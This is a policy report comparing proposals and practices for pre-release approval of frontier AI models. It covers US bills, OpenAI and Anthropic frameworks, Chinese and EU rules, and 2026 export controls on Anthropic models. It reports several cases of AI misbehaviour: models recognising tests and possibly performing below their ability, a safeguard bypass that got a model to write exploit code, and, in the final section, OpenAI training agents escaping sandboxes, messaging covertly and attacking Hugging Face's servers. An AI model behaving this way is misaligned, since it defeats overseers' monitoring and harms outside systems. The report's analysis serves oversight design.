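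2. Before training, the company applies for a "Training Authorization". It describes the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's capabilities to develop. The regulator must grant the authorization, which includes verification of the agreed safety and security measures, before the run can start.
3. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides write a "Certification Basis" and a certification plan. The first lists every requirement that the model must meet before deployment. The second describes an experiment to demonstrate each one.
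4. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
5. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that states where and how the company may lawfully deploy it. The card comes with instructions for keeping the model safe and secure afterwards.

One requirement might be that the model, with its safeguards on, gives people without scientific training no significant help in making a pathogen. The company could propose an experiment in which half of a group of volunteers use the model and half use only a search engine to attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Because the company and the government choose the experiments while the model is still being trained, the company has less opportunity to pick tests that the finished model happens to pass.

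Because this scheme combines a training permit with a model approval, it can address some of the problems that Carpenter and Ezell identify. The deployment card defines the product as a model used under stated conditions, so a company cleared to offer a monitored service could not publish the weights under that approval. Security requirements before and during training reduce the risk that a dangerous model spreads before anyone has assessed it.

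The scheme does less to address deep uncertainty. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a regulator would struggle to write a complete list of requirements and find a reliable experiment for each. It also warns that companies might deploy models without permission, particularly inside their own offices, that a computing threshold might be a poor way to exclude safe models from the scheme, and that the process might slow American innovation. The paper's most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluations and the tracking of large-scale computing, and to begin specifying when a model is ready for deployment.

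Aviation's record is the main evidence for the approach. When Salvador wrote, US commercial aviation had seen two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people, although the airliner's design did not cause it. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more relevant counterexample. The FAA approved it in 2017 as a modification of an older aircraft and relied on Boeing employees for much of the checking. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

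Even a mature approval system can fail when the applicant understands the product much better than the regulator does. AI regulators would start in that position, without the decades of accident investigations from which aviation officials learned what to test.

### A test that nobody has to pass

Legislators have borrowed parts of this approach, and their proposals differ in what they require before a developer may release a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sounds more like model approval than it is. Two years earlier, in a framework published by Blumenthal's office, they had proposed licensing developers.

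Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for government testing before release. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to participate in a new testing program at the Department of Energy and to supply the materials the department requests, which can include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

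The program would "offer" standardized and classified testing and give the developer a report on the risks, but nothing in the bill makes release depend on the findings. A developer that had joined the program and handed over everything the department requested could release a model that had done terribly in the tests. It could also release one that the department had not yet tested, unless officials treated waiting for the test as part of "participation", which the bill does not specify.

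The bill therefore makes release conditional on the developer's cooperation. It defines deployment as giving somebody access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it as open source, so a developer can use a system internally without complying first. But the two duties may apply much earlier, because a company counts as a covered developer once it has taken steps to start a training run.

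This design makes sense as a way to gather evidence. The program would last seven years unless Congress renewed it, and within 360 days of the law's enactment the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Congress would learn what tests can show before deciding whether a failed test should stop a release. But a dangerous result in the meantime would give the department no new power. Officials would also hold copies of valuable weights, giving thieves another target.

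*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### OpenAI's evaluator and Anthropic's conditional ban

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for federal law in June 2026, eight days apart. Both want outsiders to evaluate the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly in an evaluation.

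According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, which Khan (2026) reproduces with commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is far more cautious about government control. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the capabilities and safeguards of the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, once it had the necessary staff and expertise. But its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them.

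If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This resembles the drug law before 1962, except that CAISI could not object even if it finished in time. A developer could read a report that its model would help terrorists, publish the report and release the model the same day. It would still face bad publicity and possible liability for severe harm, which would deter most companies from doing this.

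Khan considers that combination workable for most risks but weak for catastrophic ones, since a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. Khan also criticizes the deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when evaluators had the most work. A limited extension would be safer than automatic permission. The blueprint would also preempt state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that Congress could override those laws years before CAISI had the methods to replace them.

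OpenAI argues against a power to block models because no single institution should be the gatekeeper, and because delays would discourage companies from releasing models gradually and learning from their use. The first concern is reasonable, since an official who could veto a model might abuse that power by demanding favors or objecting to the political views in its output.

Anthropic addresses the same worry by proposing to give the government power but restrict its use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) turns this proposal into options for legislators.

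The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of enactment, the developer would have to start hiring independent evaluators regularly. It would also publish a risk report at least twice a year and a "system card" for each model that is materially more capable or less protected than its predecessors. The card would describe the model's capabilities and the tests it underwent.

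An agency would review these documents and could act on four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

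The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. The ban would work much like suspending a developer license, although the company would never have needed one. Oddly, a company with a dangerous model might have to delay a safer successor while the dangerous one stayed on sale, unless the agency considered the case extreme enough to restrict it.

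Nothing in the framework requires official consent before release, so it is closer to a power to block than to the aviation system Amodei takes as a model.

Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of that power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any remedy, with a faster procedure for imminent risks. It might have to treat equally capable models alike. Or it might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. This last restriction would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would also make the agency depend on the evaluators to find dangers. If government scientists found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency could not act on it.

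Companies would then have a strong reason to hire lenient evaluators. The framework proposes that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign good ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests that a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself. Khan argues that this could be quicker than creating an industry of private assessors, because the country has only about five frontier developers.

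### From a power to block to a required yes

According to Stan, a draft under negotiation in the Senate in September 2026 would have given the government the more direct power to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have imposed a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

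A model that the secretary never asked about could still reach the public without review. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have, and they published no text. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

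The newest bills go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, an important change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have.

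Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3, 2026, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) explains that the administration already does this case by case, under an unpublished framework. The act would give that practice a legal basis. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models, so the quality of each decision would depend heavily on private testers.

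Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. By this description, developers would not need approval for each model. But the bill would cover internal deployment, which a release-only approval would not, and the government would collect its own evidence.

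The comparison is a reason not to rank laws only by whether they require approval before release. An agency that must approve every release but relies on reports with little detail may stop fewer dangerous models than one whose staff are already on site at the developer and can intervene. But the power to block a model won't help if officials are slow or reluctant to use it.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would be available almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Several generations of models could come out in that time without having to meet the new standards.

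### Filing in China and self-assessment in the European Union

China requires something close to approval, though the official term is filing. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Measures refer to older rules on algorithms, which give providers ten working days after launch to file, so on paper the filing resembles record-keeping.

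In practice, officials review and test a generative AI service before it opens to the public, and can decline to accept the filing. A provider that hears nothing cannot safely launch, so these services in effect need approval. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after the first group of companies had received clearance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services.

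Approval covers a public service built on a model, and the tests mostly assess its output. A 2024 technical standard called for providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Under the standard, a model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Many of the risks concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so they are a poor guide to controlling an AI system that could escape from a laboratory or help steal its own weights.

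The European Union does not require approval for general-purpose models, although it does for types of car. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10²⁵-operation threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally before it goes on the market.

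The company can release the model without waiting for the office to agree with its report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. European officials can therefore intervene, mainly after the fact, but cannot make a developer wait for their consent.

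| Rule or proposal | What must happen before release | Can officials stop the model? | Does release need a yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The developer joins the testing program and supplies what officials request | Only if the developer has not cooperated | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluates the model, unless it misses the deadline | No | No |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer meets its testing and reporting duties | Yes, for listed violations | No |
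| Senate draft | The developer takes reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | Yes, subject to court review | No |
| SAFE AI Act | The model meets government standards and evaluators test it | Yes | Apparently not |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator approves the model | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The provider assesses and reduces the risks | Yes, mainly after release | No |
| China's measures | The provider assesses the service and officials accept its filing | Yes | In practice, for many public services |

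### Tests that miss dangerous abilities

Model approval depends on testing to produce good evidence, but testers may miss an ability that a model has. A model that cannot hack into a network in a single response may succeed with better instructions, suitable software and several hours to work. Users will keep discovering such methods for months after the official tests end. S. 2938 would require tests that match or exceed the methods attackers are likely to use, but officials can only estimate what those will be.

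More troubling, the model might recognize the test and behave differently. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. Regulators had approved the cars using accurate measurements that gave little indication of how they ran on the road.

Training can produce an AI model that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, without any programmer intending it, because the two often look different. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from evaluations and those from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. This showed that the model could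 tell the difference when asked, but not that it would use the knowledge to hide anything. Newer models are much more capable, though, and a regulator cannot assume that they will miss clues that a 2025 model noticed.

Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by building scenarios from records of real use. They can also train a copy of the model to perform a dangerous task as well as possible, which is more likely to reveal a hidden ability. Researchers can examine the model's internal computations for signs that it has recognized a test, and suppress those signs to see whether its behavior changes. These methods require access to the weights or to detailed records, so an authority that only sends questions to a finished chatbot will learn much less.

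Failing a safety test is stronger evidence than passing one. A model that designs a working cyberattack for the testers certainly has the ability, while one that does not may lack the ability, lack the right tools or be performing below its ability. Officials can therefore be fairly confident when they refuse a model but should be cautious when they approve one. They could allow limited access first, require continued monitoring and treat inadequate testing as a reason to refuse. Refusing on those grounds works only if the applicant has to prove that the model is safe. If officials must prove danger before they can block a release, as in the Senate draft, gaps in the tests favor the developer.

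Khan points out that no accepted ways exist to measure two of the gravest risks, loss of control and AI that improves itself. A government that demanded proof of safety on both would have to refuse every model or accept evidence it knew was weak.

### Is an approval rule a license to publish?

The other objection is constitutional. US courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule or order that prevents speech before it takes place, is unconstitutional. A developer who wants to post a model's weights for anyone to download could argue that the weights are information and that the government is demanding a license to publish them. The objection matters because it applies to open release, which nobody can undo and for which advance review is most valuable.

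The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and US export rules required him to get a license first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding.

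The panel had also stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Hardly anyone reads a model's weights for that purpose. Weights are more like the machine-readable version of a program, which exists mainly to make a computer do something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could defend an approval rule in the same way if it refused models because they could break into computer systems. That defense would be harder if the government refused a model because of the information in its answers, and impossible if the reason was the political opinions in them.

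A court that treated the rule as a restraint on speech might still uphold it if the approval procedure were fair. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period, and that to ban a film it must go to court and bear the burden of proof. The court must then rule promptly. The Supreme Court has been less demanding of permits that do not depend on content, such as those for large gatherings in a park.

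The *Freedman* requirements would be hard to reconcile with pre-approval. If they applied to weights, an agency could not block a model's release by leaving an application unanswered. It would have to approve the model by the deadline or ask a judge to stop the release. Anthropic's option of enforcement through the courts would nearly meet this requirement, but under the Senate draft the developer would have to sue. Testers who need months to examine a model would struggle to meet a short deadline, though Congress could help by giving them access during training.

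The objection is weaker when a company keeps the weights and sells access through a website. A rule against offering that service does not stop anyone from publishing a file, although the company might still argue that the model's answers are speech. A legislature worried about losing in court could therefore write separate provisions for online access and downloadable weights, so that if a court struck down the provision on weights, the one on online access would stay in force.

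## Case-by-case clearance of models in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding, one model at a time, who could use the newest AI systems. Congress had passed no law requiring this, and President Trump had just signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Officials relied on an export rule in one case and on a request in the other.

### An offer to test models before release

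Officials were worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at cybersecurity work, including work useful to attackers, and shared it only with selected partners. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials then compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", but the order Trump signed on June 2 took a different approach.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help select. Under the order's wording, the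 partners' early access comes after the government's, so the public could wait longer than 30 days, although lawyers and reporters often describe the period as 30 days before *public* release.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The section therefore creates no power to license models, but agencies can still use powers they already have under other laws. A later clause expressly preserves those powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order.

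### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

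On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could still lawfully serve Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

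Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern, and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It also said that the US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, though this cooperation had not given Anthropic a decision it could rely on.

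The department removed the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex and to its own foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On June 30 he ended the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

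In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised government testers expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. It still maintained the bypass had revealed nothing special, because every other model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders with access to the report could check it.

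The government stayed involved after the legal controls ended. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which further partners could use Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to initially offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

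OpenAI agreed, and began the limited preview on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the preview a short-term step and the best path to a wide release, but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

On July 8, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

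*Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company made "many changes" during talks with the U.S. but did not specify them. He supported government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

### The unpublished framework

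On August 3, the White House said the voluntary framework required by the June order was complete. The next day, officials went over it with representatives of more than ten companies and said they would not publish it. The Next Web reported that the test and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

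Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares developers of open models from review, but it leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse. The government could make Anthropic turn off Fable 5 only because Anthropic still controlled the weights.

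Secrecy also affects competition. Companies outside the August meeting might not volunteer for a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published. A large developer that has read the framework can prepare its tests and staff before it finishes a model, while a newcomer may not learn what officials want until its model is ready to sell.

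The interventions of June and July remain the best documented, and the public record of later releases is much thinner. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Without published decisions, it is hard to tell whether any later delay occurred because officials objected or because the developer was not ready.

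### How an export rule can require a license for a named model

Most US export controls work from a public list. An exporter looks up its product and the destination to find out whether it needs a license. But Commerce Department officials can also use a general power from Congress to privately inform a single company that it needs a license for certain exports, even if those exports were previously unrestricted. The department has often used these "is-informed" letters to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

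Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for using this ground to restrict every foreign person in the world. A Canadian accountant needed a license just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The department could reply that a spy can open an account from any country.

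It is less clear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its chatbot. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Giving someone the weights would probably qualify. But a Fable user sends prompts and receives answers without seeing the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is "a considerable stretch" to call this a release. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access.

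The department's best argument may be that a rival could acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights, by asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. A counterargument is that the deemed-export rule excludes machine-readable software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, so there was little left for an injunction to stop.

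A statute requiring approval of all such models would instead define a class of models, for instance by computing power or test results, and require every developer of a model in that class to apply. Lutnick's letter named two products and set no general test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale without a license, although Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. An approval statute could also protect the public from domestic misuse, whereas export controls apply only when a foreign person or destination is involved. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 throughout.

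### A model and its audience

Going by the three questions from the first section, the government was authorizing the release of specific models to specific recipients. An application to the Commerce Department would have had to identify the model and its recipients. OpenAI likewise showed officials its new models' capabilities and told them which partners would take part in the preview. The government was not deciding in either case whether the company could be an AI developer.

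A new model or a new audience required a new decision. The June 12 letter did not affect Anthropic's older models, and after June 26 the company could serve only the organizations in the annex. If Lutnick had removed an organization from the annex, Anthropic would have needed a license to serve foreign nationals there, but it could still have sold that organization its other models.

Officials were therefore clearing a particular model for a particular audience. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so the weights alone cannot explain the decisions. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because only a short list of organizations approved by officials could use it. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its safeguards mattered more. *Certified Safe* proposes a deployment card that would make the same distinction openly. The June 12 letter also restricted foreign employees'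 use of the models inside Anthropic, which a rule limited to public release would not have covered.

Whether each intervention amounted to pre-approval depends on what would have happened if officials had never replied.

| | What the government told the company | Legal result if officials never replied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | It could offer a covered model for testing | The company could release the model |
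| June 12 letter to Anthropic | It needed a license to give foreign nationals access | Access for foreign nationals remained unlawful |
| Request to OpenAI | It should start with approved partners | The company could release the model to everyone |

Only the letter to Anthropic made pre-approval a legal requirement. Lutnick first narrowed that requirement and then withdrew it, so even in that case the models returned without a license.

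### Was this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, makes the fullest argument that these clearances amounted to licensing. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which made a request to OpenAI two weeks later voluntary "in name only".

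The order of events supports much of this. OpenAI had planned an open launch, changed the plan at the government's request while Anthropic's models were still offline, and then waited for a favorable signal. In *White House Summons AI Giants to a Closed-Door Meeting* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji made a similar point. She called the arrangement a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model.

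The word "system" is the weak part of the argument, because two interventions within a month do not establish that every frontier model needed clearance. Companies also sometimes stagger releases for their own reasons, as Anthropic did in April. The August framework might have made the practice general, but outsiders cannot confirm this without reading it.

The administration gave two defenses. The first was that participation was voluntary. This is legally correct for OpenAI, since no known order prevented it from releasing GPT-5.6, but not for Anthropic, which faced prosecution if it gave foreigners access without a license. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, the White House said that companies need no permission, which is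 hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post.

The second defense, that the controls were a national security measure, may be true, but it does not answer the charge, because the controls still took the form of a license requirement. The government also tries to prevent attacks by licensing laboratories that keep anthrax. National security would justify the controls if the danger was serious enough. Anthropic's tests suggest that this bypass was not that serious, although officials might reasonably have worried that a model with Mythos's abilities would have other, undiscovered weaknesses.

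"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is too mild for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were legally subject to a license requirement for 18 days.

### Control without published criteria, deadlines or appeal

The government's informal approach had the advantage of speed. Officials restricted Fable 5 three days after its release and obtained a new safeguard for it within weeks, while Congress was still debating bills that would give the government the power to block models.

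Nobody outside the government could tell what a developer had to prove. Anthropic pointed out that no model can resist every attempt to bypass its safeguards, so a rule of recalling any model with one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases. By the time the controls ended, the company had begun to draft a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, and how easy they are to use and to discover. A regulator with published criteria would have needed something like this scale before it acted.

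Officials also did not have to decide by a set date or explain the decision to an independent reviewer. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the controls and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The 2018 export law exempts the department's decisions from the usual provisions for judicial review of agency action, so a challenger has to find another basis for a lawsuit. OpenAI did not even have a formal decision to appeal.

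This much discretion invites favoritism. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples, in which officials secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. It also notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk. If the government published its reasons, it would be easier to tell whether it had made a decision for security or as a reprisal.

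These faults arose because there were no rules, so they are weak evidence against a statute that would set some. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court by the evening of Monday, June 15, to keep Lutnick's letter in force.

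Clearance under a statute might still take longer. OpenAI waited 13 days between its preview and its public launch, less than the 30 days of testing the executive order allows and far less than the year or so of a standard drug review. Two hurried cases about hacking are also weak evidence of how well officials would judge other dangers, or whether they would have refused a model that a company could not fix.

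## Cases that test the three categories

In June 2026, while officials in Washington were deciding who could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI was training other models it never meant to release. In July, copies of one of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A rule requiring approval for public releases would not have applied to that model. Other problems for the three categories can arise when a developer updates an approved model, somebody gives it better tools, a stranger modifies or steals its weights, or a small company trains a cheap model on its answers.

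### A model that never leaves the company

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems began during training. OpenAI ran agents (copies of a model that each use software tools to work on a task) in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. In many training exercises, the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate. On May 12 an agent left a note for others in a shared internal service, and on May 26 an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed such behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing.

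One of the tests, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden answer. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Stuck agents began looking for solutions on other companies' systems, and on July 11 they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behavior inside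 a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI would almost certainly have held a developer license, so a license could have helped only through its conditions. A duty to report any unauthorized internet access could have alerted officials six weeks before the attack. Another condition might require automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, but this is company policy, which OpenAI can drop whenever it wants. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight.

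A training permit would have applied at the right time, if the run was large enough to need one. But an official who read the application in April would probably have approved it, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and nobody knew about the flaws that the agents later used to escape. A stopping condition, such as halting the run if an agent reached the internet, would have been more useful than the initial decision. Even so, the break-in happened during an evaluation, when a permit limited to training might already have expired. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks after the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), but it did so voluntarily.

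Extending model approval to internal use could close the gap, but it could also block the tests that approval would depend on. ExploitGym was such a test, measuring what the models could do. Testers often remove safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, as OpenAI did here. If the law forbade all internal use before approval, nobody could lawfully gather this evidence. Drug law solves this problem by regulating trials separately from sales. An approval scheme for AI would similarly need a separate permission for testing, with its own rules on isolation and monitoring.

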